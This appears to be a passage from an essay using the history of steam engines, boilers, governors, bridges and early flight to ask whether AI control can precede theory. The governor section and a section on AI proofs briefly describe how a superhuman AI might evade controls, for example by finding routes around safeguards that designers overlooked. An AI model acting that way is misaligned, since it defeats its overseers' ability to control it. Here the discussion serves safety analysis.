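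A theory would have spared them some false hopes. Arthur Woolf, another engineer in Cornwall, claimed that one engine would have reached a duty of 800 million, an efficiency of almost 90 per cent, if steam had not leaked past the piston. At Binner Downs the steam was at about 418 K and the condensing water left at about 313 K. The formula that physicists later built on Carnot's work limits an engine working between those temperatures to an efficiency of 25 per cent, or a duty of about 225 million. Trevithick doubted Woolf's story, but he had no way to show that it was impossible.

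### What Watt owed to Joseph Black

In a conversation about how AI might invent nanotechnology (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that the deep principles governing engines had not been crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky replied that this was "not historically true at all", because people had to understand quantities of heat first and steam engines did not work "until the math was there". If "the math" means thermodynamics, he is wrong, because Newcomen's design was 112 years old when Carnot published.

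*The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column in Quanta Magazine, gives an account like LeCun's, in which the laws of thermodynamics emerged from a long and confusing period of practical work on engines.

A commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing to earlier science. On this account, Denis Papin's research on pressure prepared the way for Savery and Newcomen, whose crude engines were useful only for pumping out mines. Watt's condenser then made steam widely useful, and it was based on the work of his friend Joseph Black, a Glasgow chemist who measured heat.

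The part about pressure is correct but incomplete. Experimenters had known since the 1640s that the atmosphere has weight, and in 1690 Papin used condensing steam to make the atmosphere push down a piston in a small tube. This knowledge also works as a simple design theory. If the vacuum lets the atmosphere push with 10 pounds per square inch, a piston two feet across, with an area of about 450 square inches, will pull with about 4,500 pounds. It is uncertain whether Newcomen had read any of this.

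The part about Black is harder to judge. Black had discovered latent heat, the large amount of heat that water absorbs as it boils away without getting any hotter. Steam releases this heat when it condenses, so it can bring five or six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. Black wrote in his lectures that his discovery had helped the public by giving Watt the idea for his improvement to the engine. John Robison, who edited the lectures, described Watt as Black's pupil.

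In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt thanked Black for teaching him about latent heat, but wrote that he "never did, nor could" consider his improvements to have originated in what Black told him. He had not attended Black's lectures because his business left him no time. He also quoted Black's statement, written for a patent trial in 1796–7, that Watt was the sole inventor. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Black was helping a friend win a lawsuit and Watt was defending his reputation.

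Watt's list of what people already knew is more useful evidence. They knew that steam condenses on cold bodies and warms them, and that water in a vacuum boils below 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Warm water left in Newcomen's cylinder would therefore boil and spoil the vacuum, so the engineman had to cool the cylinder to get a strong stroke but keep it hot to save steam. Separating the condenser from the cylinder removes this conflict, and a person could see that without knowing about latent heat. Latent heat explains why the condenser needs so much cold water.

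Later writers differ on how the science of heat and Watt's work on the engine influenced each other. Andrew Carnegie's biography of Watt, in the chapter *Captured By Steam*, treats latent heat as the fact that led Watt to his result. *James Watt, Chemist* (2014) describes influence in the other direction as well, since Watt's experiments on steam, done partly to improve the engine, led him to a chemistry of heat that went beyond Black's.

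Ngo's claim holds, with one qualification. The engine builders did have a sound idea of atmospheric pressure and, by Watt's time, careful measurements of heat. But they had no general theory of how heat becomes work, and no idea how much work heat could produce.

### Boilers and the price of learning

Watt never built an engine that ran on the pressure of steam alone, and he discouraged others from doing so. Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) gives the obvious reason that boilers were apt to explode and kill anyone nearby. Savery's pumps already had a reputation for exploding, and Papin had put a safety valve on his "digester", an early pressure cooker. The danger was real, though some suspected Watt of protecting his business from competition. The water in a high-pressure boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point. If the shell splits, the pressure drops, much of the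 water flashes into steam, and the expanding steam can tear the boiler apart.

One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. According to a historian quoted in *why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), the boy trained to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick afterwards added a second valve that the operator could not reach and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low.

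The worst losses came on American rivers, where steamboats ran at high pressure because the engines were cheap and fuel was plentiful. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines on steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the resolution died partly because Congress had "virtually no information" about boilers. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what was probably the first federal grant for scientific research.

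Engineers did have some design theory. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. A typical river boiler was 42 inches across, with wrought-iron walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch, and good wrought iron breaks at around 50,000. By this formula, the boiler was more than five times as strong as it had to be. But the formula leaves out rust, bad iron, the weakness of riveted seams and the strength that iron loses when it overheats.

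Overheating was a common hazard on the boats because the main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler. When a boat stopped at a dock, the pump stopped too, but the crew kept the fire going so that they could leave quickly. The water level fell and exposed hot metal to the fire. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous, but not why.

Between 1831 and 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular explanations of boiler explosions, and even blew up boilers in a quarry. Some people believed that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team found that this did not happen. Others thought that cold water meeting very hot, dry steam would flash into vapour and raise the pressure. In the experiments the pressure fell, and it fell further when the team injected more water. The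 team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, which pointed to weakness in the boiler itself.

These results spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people were still arguing about the causes ten years later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Congress acted before everyone agreed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that year. It required boiler inspections twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria, and the owner of each boat paid the inspector's $5 fee. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, since many owners could not afford to pay damages.

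The law of 1852 was much tougher. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. The test is fairly safe because water hardly compresses, so a boiler that splits during it releases little energy. The law also required good iron, an adequate supply of water and a safety valve in a locked case, similar to the one Trevithick had adopted after Greenwich. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*).

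Langlois and colleagues estimated yearly rates of explosions and deaths for the western rivers, and the table gives simple averages of their figures.

| Years | Federal law | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None until 1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–52 | Law of 1838 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | Law of 1852 | 2 | 28 |

When Langlois and colleagues allowed for the fall in the explosion rate that began before 1838, they found that only the second law had a detectable effect, although the averages suggest that both helped. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the gap was smaller, with a rate of 3.7 expected from the trend and an actual rate of 2.2. Langlois and colleagues attribute the trend to many small improvements by boilermakers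 and crews, including an independent pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped.

Their findings conflict with Leveson's harsher reading of the same history. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that technology has often run ahead of its science, and that the result has always been more accidents until the science caught up. Leveson says that attempts to add safety devices to boilers failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside the boilers, and that accident rates fell rapidly only well after the middle of the century. But on the western rivers, the explosion rate had fallen by almost three-quarters before the law of 1852. So practice made boilers safer without much theory, though she is right that it did so slowly and that many people died in the meantime.

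The number of people at risk also grew as the rate fell. Passenger traffic on the western rivers increased more than fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. The estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths there in 1852, about 10 in 1853 and roughly 140 in 1859. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, gives a toll of more than 700 for seven explosions in the eight months before the law, which is hard to reconcile with the 240 unless most of those deaths happened on other waters. The Langlois series ends in 1860, so it leaves out the *Sultana*, whose boilers exploded near Memphis in 1865, under the tougher law, and killed well over a thousand people.

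Factory boilers went on exploding into the twentieth century. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules in response, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then drew up a model code that any state could adopt. It approved the code in 1914 and published it in 1915. The central formula is the old one for stress with two corrections:

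allowed pressure = (strength of plate × thickness × seam efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Seam efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's strength. The safety factor for a new boiler was at least five. If the river boiler's seams, with a single row of rivets, were 56 per cent as strong as the plate, the formula would allow (50,000 × 0.25 × 0.56) ÷ (21 × 5), or about 67 pounds per square inch, compared with up to 110 under the law of 1852.

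Engineers settled on the safety factor of five because smaller margins had proved inadequate, not because a theory of boilers implied it. The factor covers whatever the formula leaves out. The rules on valves, materials and inspection in the rest of the code were also responses to particular ways boilers had failed.

### Watt's governor and Maxwell's condition

Even a well-made steam engine speeds up when its load drops, as when a mill disconnects half its looms. To keep the speed steady as the load changed, Watt fitted his engines in 1788 with a flyball governor, adapting a device that millers already used. The engine spins a vertical shaft with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outwards and pull a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The balls need only enough force to move the valve,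 so a small governor can regulate a far more powerful engine.

Watt had no mathematical theory of this, and it worked well enough that Britain had perhaps 75,000 governors by the late 1860s. Its main fault was that it never quite restored the right speed. Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), showed why. Write v for the engine's speed, V for the speed its owner wants, P for the driving power, R for the resistance, M for the inertia of the machine and F for the strength of the correction. Then

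M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

When the speed has settled, the left side is zero, so v = V + (P − R)/F. If P exceeds R by 20 units and F is 10, the engine settles 2 units too fast. A stronger correction makes the error smaller but never removes it. Maxwell called devices of this kind moderators and kept the word "governor" for those that restore the exact speed.

Inventors achieved this by adding a second moving part. While the engine runs too fast, that part keeps tightening a brake or closing the valve, and it stops only when the speed is right. By then it has often gone too far, so the engine keeps slowing and drops below the right speed. The part then reverses and overshoots the other way. Engineers called this hunting. Much the same happens when someone adjusts a shower that responds late and goes from scalding to freezing. Friction can damp hunting, and Maxwell remarked that sticky oil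 in the joints was sometimes enough, which suggests that a smoother governor could behave worse than a crude one.

George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had tried to analyse the problem in 1840 but could not solve his equation. Maxwell simplified it by considering only small disturbances around a steady speed. Each part of a small disturbance then changes with time t in proportion to e^(xt), where x is a root of an equation which, for several governors of this kind, has the form

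x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0

The coefficients a, b and c are positive numbers that depend on the machine. A negative root describes a disturbance that dies away. A pair of complex roots describes an oscillation, which dies away if their real part is negative and grows if it is positive. Maxwell found that the machine is stable only when ab is greater than c.

In the boundary case, where c equals ab, the left side factorises into (x + a)(x² + b). One root is −a, and the other two are ±√(−b), which have no real part, so the engine oscillates for ever at the same amplitude. The oscillation dies away if c is smaller and grows if c is larger.

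Suppose a = 2 and b = 3, so that ab = 6. If c = 4, the roots are about −1.65 and −0.17 ± 1.55i, so the machine is stable and each full swing is about half the size of the one before. If c = 8, the roots are about −2.25 and 0.12 ± 1.88i, so the machine is unstable and each full swing is about one and a half times the size of the one before. The disturbance grows roughly twelvefold in six swings and continues to grow until the governor reaches the end of its travel.

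In a governor designed by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, c is proportional to how strongly the moving part applies the brake, and friction on that part raises both a and b. Strengthening the brake to get tighter control may therefore push c above ab, and control is then lost. This happened when Jenkin adjusted his own governor to act faster. Regulation improved up to a point, and then the governor began to "dance" and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell's remedy was to add friction by hanging a weight from the moving part in a thick liquid. He thought inventors had missed the problem because they naturally attended to how a governor was meant to move and ignored the other ways it could move.

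The theory was incomplete when Maxwell published it. He derived a fifth-degree equation for a combination of two governors and found two conditions necessary for stability, but he could not show that they were sufficient. He added that somebody had already built and used this combined governor. Edward Routh solved the general problem in 1877. Most engineers ignored Maxwell's paper for decades, partly because it was hard to follow.

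For eighty years, people used governors to control much stronger steam engines without a theory of when this would work. This disproves the general claim that something weaker can never control something stronger, and shows that control does not always require proof first. Failures were usually mild, because an engineer who saw the shaft jerking could shut off the steam and loosen the adjustment.

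The case is much weaker evidence about a machine that can reason. Ellen describes control of AI as a loop that detects, models, simulates, compares and corrects. Watt's governor only detects, compares and corrects. It needs no model or simulation because the engine responds to a half-closed valve in the same way every time. An engine does not model its governor, and Maxwell's equations do not cover an engine that finds another supply of steam or learns to run fast while the balls hang low. A superhuman AI might do the equivalent, and then a, b and c would no longer be fixed numbers that an engineer could measure in advance.

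## Bridges before and after structural theory

People built steam-engine governors for eighty years without a theory of how they worked, and masonry arches for thousands of years. Later bridge builders had theories to calculate with, but in 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which satisfied the accepted theory, collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

### Arches built by proportion

Builders in Mesopotamia made the first arches about 6,000 years ago, but nobody used a scientific theory of structures to design them until the nineteenth century, according to *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006). Builders used rules of proportion instead. One late Gothic manual set the thickness of a choir's walls at a tenth of its span, and the depth of the buttresses at three-tenths of the span. Ingenia's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* traces such rules back to a builder's manual of about 600 BC, part of which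 survives in the book of Ezekiel. The rules ignored the strength of stone, and builders used the same fractions for a chapel as for a cathedral.

Galileo attacked this practice in 1638. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but gives its cross-section only four times the area, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A beam that keeps growing in proportion must eventually break under its own weight. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) notes that Galileo supported this with stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up even though their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones. He concluded that nobody could build enormous palaces or temples.

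He was right about beams but wrong about temples. As Huerta explains, the stone in a large building is usually so far from crushing that doubling the stress makes little difference. The main piers of St Peter's in Rome carry a stress of about 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, while a medium sandstone crushes at about 20.

A masonry arch is much more likely to fail by folding than by crushing. Each stone pushes on the next, and the line of thrust, which joins the points where they push, must stay inside the masonry. Where the line touches the edge, the joint can open like a hinge, and an arch with enough hinges collapses. Whether the line fits inside depends on the arch's shape, not its size, so a builder could safely copy a proven arch at twice the scale. Huerta adds in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault* that builders could learn from small models for the same reason.

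A semicircular arch must be at least about one-eighteenth as thick as its span, and a typical safe arch is twice that thick. Huerta calculates that a sandstone arch of this kind could span about 128 metres before the strength of the stone mattered as much as the shape. The longest stone arch bridge he lists spans 120 metres. The medieval masons therefore stayed within the limits of their rules without knowing what those limits were.

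Jacques Heyman supplied the missing guarantee in 1966, when he showed that a masonry arch will not collapse if at least one line of thrust can be drawn inside it, even if the real forces follow a different line. His proof assumes that the stones never crush or slide and that the joints do not resist being pulled apart. These assumptions suit a cathedral but not an iron railway bridge.

### Iron bridges and the safety factor

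Iron let engineers build with slender beams and struts loaded much closer to their breaking point, so Galileo's argument now applied. Slender parts can also buckle, bowing sideways under a load too small to crush them. The rules of proportion developed for stone did not protect against buckling.

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester had cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron ties. Its span of almost 100 feet was the longest of its type. Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, reports in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846 because so many similar bridges appeared to work. The bridge collapsed under a train on 24 May 1847, just after workers had added gravel to the track bed, and five people died. Brady explains in *The 30-year failure cycle* that engineers thought the ties provided reserve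 strength, but the ties compressed and bent the girders, which then buckled sideways.

On 28 December 1879 a gale blew the highest girders of the Tay Bridge at Dundee into the river, along with a train, killing everyone aboard. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 75, but only 59 victims are known. The court of inquiry blamed the cross-bracing and its fastenings. According to Petroski, the engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what it might have been that night. A later study of photographs found broken lugs on the bracing, which suggests that passing trains had already weakened it.

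As with boilers, engineers normally allow for such errors with a safety factor, which is the strength of a part divided by the load they expect it to carry. Suppose a designer expects the wind to push on a bridge pier with a force of 10 tons, and braces the pier to withstand 40. The safety factor is 4. If bad iron halves the strength, the pier can still withstand 20 tons, twice the expected load. But if the wind actually pushes with 50 tons, five times the estimate, even a perfectly made pier fails, because its real safety factor was 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Designers therefore need to know the load in order to know the real safety factor.

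The safety factor must also apply to the right kind of failure. Huerta gives the example of an arch with a span of 18 metres, which must be about 1 metre thick to stand at all. Adding only 8 centimetres would keep the stress down to a fifth of the stone's crushing strength. The arch would then have a safety factor of 5 against crushing but still be on the verge of folding. It would be much safer if a mason doubled the minimum thickness, although the safety factor, measured by thickness, would be only 2.

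A royal commission found that the designers of the Quebec Bridge had underestimated a more basic load, the weight of the bridge itself, and had not corrected the figure in time. The bridge over the St Lawrence was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, the longest of any cantilever bridge (one whose arms reach out from the piers towards each other). It collapsed during construction in 1907 when members under compression buckled, and 75 of the 86 workers present died. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had recommended making the span 200 feet longer, and he never visited the construction site.

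### Tacoma Narrows

Storms destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. John Roebling studied such failures before designing his own bridges, including the Brooklyn Bridge, and used deep trusses and diagonal stays to keep the decks steady. This worked so well that later engineers stopped considering that wind could move a deck up and down.

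They also had a better theory of how a suspension bridge carries traffic. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan published this deflection theory in 1888, and Leon Moisseiff used it for the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. Its central equation is

EI w″″ − (H + h) w″ + (q/H) h = p

Here w is how far the deck sinks at a given point, p is the traffic load there and q is the weight of the bridge per foot. EI is the bending stiffness of the deck and its girders, H is the horizontal pull in the cables due to the weight of the bridge, and h is the extra pull due to traffic. Each prime mark means a rate of change along the deck. The first term is the load that the deck carries by bending, and the other two are the load that the cables carry. The earlier elastic theory left out the middle term, which is the extra support the cables provide as they change shape.

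In a long, heavy bridge H is very large, so the cables carry most of the load and the deck needs little stiffness. This is correct, and engineers still use the theory. *On the well-posedness and efficient approximation for the classical Melan equation* (2026) reports that experience since 1909 has continually confirmed its accuracy. The theory also saved hundreds of tons of steel per bridge, and designers made their decks steadily lighter and narrower.

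Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer for the Tacoma bridge, proposed a deck with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep and told the federal agency helping to pay for the bridge that his changes would cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million. WSDOT gives the resulting dimensions alongside those of two other bridges of the time.

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Width (feet) | Girder depth (feet) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
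|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |

According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, an older rule of thumb limited a bridge's span to 150 times its depth. The rule was cruder than the theory behind the bridge that collapsed, but following it would have prevented the collapse. Eldridge's trusses would have met the limit, and engineers who have since studied his design believe his bridge would still be standing.

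Melan's equation describes a deck at rest under a load. It does not include time, twisting or moving air. Designers treated wind as a steady sideways push, calculated that separately and made the bridge strong enough to resist it. They did not calculate whether a steady wind could start the deck moving and keep adding to the motion. Aeronautical engineers were already studying this effect, called flutter, in aircraft wings. Scanlan (2002) writes in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* that these engineers had firm equations for it by the later 1930s, though he found that equations for thin wings do not fit the blunt shape of most bridge decks.

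The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to heave while workers were still building it, and people nicknamed the bridge "Galloping Gertie". It opened on 1 July 1940. According to Live Science's *Science history*, engineers fitted hydraulic jacks as shock absorbers and later tied the deck to the ground with cables, while Burt Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, tested scale models.

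Farquharson was on the bridge on 7 November 1940. That morning the deck rose and fell 38 times a minute. Shortly after 10 o'clock it suddenly began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, tilting the roadway as much as 45 degrees each way. Two men and a woman crawled to safety from their cars. Farquharson tried to rescue a dog from one of the cars, but it bit him and would not leave, and it was the only casualty of the collapse. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) recount in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that a 600-foot piece of roadway fell into Puget Sound at 11:02 and that most of the remaining main span followed about six minutes later.

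Many textbooks put the collapse down to resonance, in which a force pushes in time with an object's natural swing, as when somebody pushes a child on a swing. Scanlan and others rejected this. In their account, the deck's own twisting changed the airflow so that the wind pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. A simplified form of the equation is

J d²α/dt² + (c − b) dα/dt + kα = 0

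where α is the angle of twist, J is the deck's inertia, k is its stiffness, c is the friction that damps the motion and b is the wind's contribution to the motion. At Tacoma, b grew with the speed of the wind. When b is less than c, a twist dies away, and when b is greater than c, each swing is larger than the last, as with Maxwell's unstable governors. The strength of the steel does not appear in the equation. Stronger steel would have let the deck twist further before it broke, but would not have stopped the twisting from growing.

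The trigger for the twisting is still disputed. The official investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, thought that a slipping cable band probably started it. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) cites several writers who find no consensus. The investigators concluded that the bridge was strong enough for all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, but that the usual standards for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones (reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse".

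Engineers kept the deflection theory and added what it had left out. Invention & Technology reports that an advisory board studied wind on suspension bridges from 1942 to 1954. Farquharson's university tested designs for the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel. The new bridge opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep and deck gratings to let the wind through. A later chapter of WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* notes that every bridge built with federal money must now have a wind-tunnel analysis of its preliminary design. Scanlan, writing in 2002, knew of no comparable wind disaster since 1940.

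### A failure every thirty years

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Among them they noticed a series of major bridge failures about thirty years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. Two of the box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970. According to Firth's *Learning from history*, four people died at Milford Haven in Wales and 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne.

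As Brady summarises their explanation, each bridge was of an accepted type, and its designer had generally followed accepted practice. Some effect that had been too weak to matter in the early, smaller bridges of that type became the most important one as designers made bridges longer or more slender. The result was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Warnings had usually appeared, such as the vibrations in other suspension bridges before Tacoma. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years was long enough for a new generation of engineers to forget the original assumptions behind their methods.

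The explanation is more convincing than the timing. Five cases chosen from 143 accidents are weak evidence of a cycle, and Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion rather than "a serious observation". Petroski took it more seriously and predicted in the 1990s that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables fixed directly to its towers, might fail around 2000. None did, but his prediction was flexible enough to be hard to refute. He instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed alarmingly under crowds in 1999 and 2000. Both fit the explanation, because designers had ignored the sideways push of people walking, but neither fell. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover magazine that it might still be in the range, though he later decided that it did not fit.

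The Tay Bridge also fits the explanation imperfectly. Its spans were no longer than those of other bridges of the time, though Bouch had made its piers narrower and less well braced than in his earlier designs. But evidence from outside the series supports the general point. *Failed Bridges*, a post on the bridge blog Happy Pontist (2010), quotes the engineer Joachim Scheer, who found that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any modern failures. Usually, either nobody had considered the relevant possibility or somebody had been grossly rash.

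### What a proof about AI could leave out

A proof that people can control a superhuman AI would have to start from a model of the AI, its surroundings and the people in charge of it. For example, a proof that an AI cannot send a message out of its computer without an operator's approval needs a list of the ways a computer can send messages, and it does not cover any that are missing. Cryptography has had the same problem. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could discover secret keys by timing how long a computer took to use them, which the mathematical arguments for the ciphers' security did not cover. Because of a similar omission, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 greatly underestimated its power.

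A safety margin would help only with dangers that somebody had thought to measure. A developer could require an AI's chance of defeating a known safeguard to be a hundred times lower than necessary, but this would not protect against a route that avoids the safeguard altogether.

Impossibility results can also fail to apply to real systems. Galileo's reasoning about beams was sound, but he concluded from it that enormous temples could not be built, even though St Peter's was already standing. Anyone who claims to have proved that AI control is impossible likewise has to show that real systems resemble the ones in the proof.

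Omissions are probably more dangerous in AI than in bridges, because a superhuman AI trying to escape its limits might search for whatever its designers had overlooked. The wind at Tacoma exposed the effect that Moisseiff had left out without any such search. Othmar Ammann, one of the Tacoma investigators, wrote that engineers must accept errors in bridges of unprecedented size as "a price for human progress". He could say so because the failure at Tacoma was recoverable, but Yampolskiy doubts that a failure of AI control would be.

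Bridge engineers use wind tunnels partly to find effects that their equations omit. AI developers can also test their systems before relying on them. But Scanlan warned that air does not flow around a small model exactly as it does around a full-sized bridge, and that engineers had mostly assumed, without checking, that the difference was harmless. Developers who test a weaker AI to learn about a superhuman one have a similar problem, because an effect that is negligible in the weaker system may matter most in the stronger one.

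## Powered flight before the theory of lift

The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, when hardly anyone could explain how a wing produces lift, so the aeroplane fairly belongs on LeCun's list. The case is also relevant to the comparison with perpetual motion, because well-informed people had considered flight hopeless too.

### The doubters

In December 1848, a writer in Scientific American called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", as quoted by the bookseller J. F. Ptak. The magazine's 1869 article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* was more careful, describing flight as possible in theory but not in practice, because no available material was as strong and light for its bulk as a goose quill.

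People often credit Lord Kelvin, who helped establish the second law of thermodynamics, with saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* finds no authentic source for the quotation. It prints a letter of 8 December 1896 in which Kelvin declines to join the Aeronautical Society because he has "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", but he gives no argument for this view. Kelvin was writing to Baden Baden-Powell, who developed a set of four kites that carried him as high as 300 feet, according to the University of Houston.

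In his September 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared the wish to fly with the wish to square the circle. His main argument applied Galileo's reasoning about beams to flying machines. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. If a machine the size of a watch can carry a button, one twice as large will carry two or three, and a large enough one will not leave the ground at all. He thought a machine able to carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

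Newcomb claimed in an essay, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He considered the "demonstration" of this as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact could be. Today in Science History dates the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

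Newcomb's argument against powered flight was a judgement about what was practicable, and it had two large gaps. The first is that the scaling argument applies only to enlarged copies of one design, as Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out and Newcomb conceded. Newcomb's ideal metal would have been as stiff as a board in sheets a millimetre thick, but the Wrights made their wings stiff by bracing two cloth-covered surfaces with struts and wires, like a bridge truss.

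The second gap is speed. Lift increases with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can carry its doubled load per square foot by flying about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that a wing moving fast enough could support any weight, and he mentioned that the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a machine that rose from its track. He then turned to practical objections, such as how anyone could land at such a speed. The Wrights landed into a strong wind, which reduced their speed over the ground. Their first flight covered 120 feet, according to the handbook *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina*, and took about 12 seconds, so they averaged only about 7 miles per hour over the ground.

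Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but, like Galileo with temples, he applied it to designs that it did not cover.

He also believed that theory had to come first. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote, and pointed out that Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had made the discoveries behind Guglielmo Marconi's radio. He was right about radio, but the Wrights needed no new law of nature to fly. They used wood, cotton, steel wire and a petrol engine. By October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing, which met his condition about long distances.

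Birds showed that flight, unlike perpetual motion, breaks no law of nature. Newcomb answered that the bird "does not prove that man can fly", because a flying machine also has to carry a pilot who weighs more than any flying bird. He was strictly right, but the example of birds left only problems of weight, power and steering. Neither of his essays discusses gliders, although Otto Lilienthal had already made many glides in Germany, hanging from a pair of wings, by the time Newcomb wrote.

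### Measurement without an explanation

The Wrights began in 1899 by asking the Smithsonian Institution for papers on flight. From these they had a formula for lift:

L = k S V² C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the speed through the air in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the push in pounds on one square foot of flat plate that meets the air face on at one mile per hour. C is the lift of a wing as a fraction of the push on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Experimenters had to measure both k and C because nobody could derive them.

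The Wright brothers used 0.005 for the Smeaton coefficient, k, as Lilienthal had, and took the lift coefficient, C, from his tables. NASA reports that they designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, when flown as a kite in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, but it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle than planned. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, they doubted both values.

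From their own measurements, the Wrights estimated k at about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. NASA reports that published values had ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, so the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's claim that the old figure had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years seems too strong. The new k explained only part of the shortfall, because it reduces the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, still far more than the glider lifted.

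In the autumn of 1901 the brothers therefore built a wind tunnel to measure C for themselves. Their balance compared the lift of a small model wing with the push on a flat plate in the same airflow. The lift is k S V² C and the push on a plate of equal area is k S V², so dividing the first by the second gives C and cancels any error in k or the wind speed. They tested more than fifty models and concluded that Lilienthal's figures were right for his own wings but did not apply to wings of very different shapes.

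The 1903 Flyer shows how much these measurements mattered. Deters, Broughton and Selig (2004) give it a wing area of 510 square feet and a weight of 605 pounds without a pilot, or about 750 pounds with one. At 30 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the corrected k gives

L = 0.0033 × 510 × 900 × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds

This is just enough. With the accepted k of 0.005, the same calculation gives about 1,150 pounds, a surplus of 400 pounds that did not exist.

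A designer who trusted the accepted figure would probably have saved weight by making the wings smaller. By that figure, 333 square feet of wing would lift 750 pounds at 30 miles per hour. Wings of that size would actually have lifted about 495 pounds, less than the weight of the empty Flyer. To lift 750 pounds with them, the Flyer's weak engine would have had to bring them to about 37 miles per hour.

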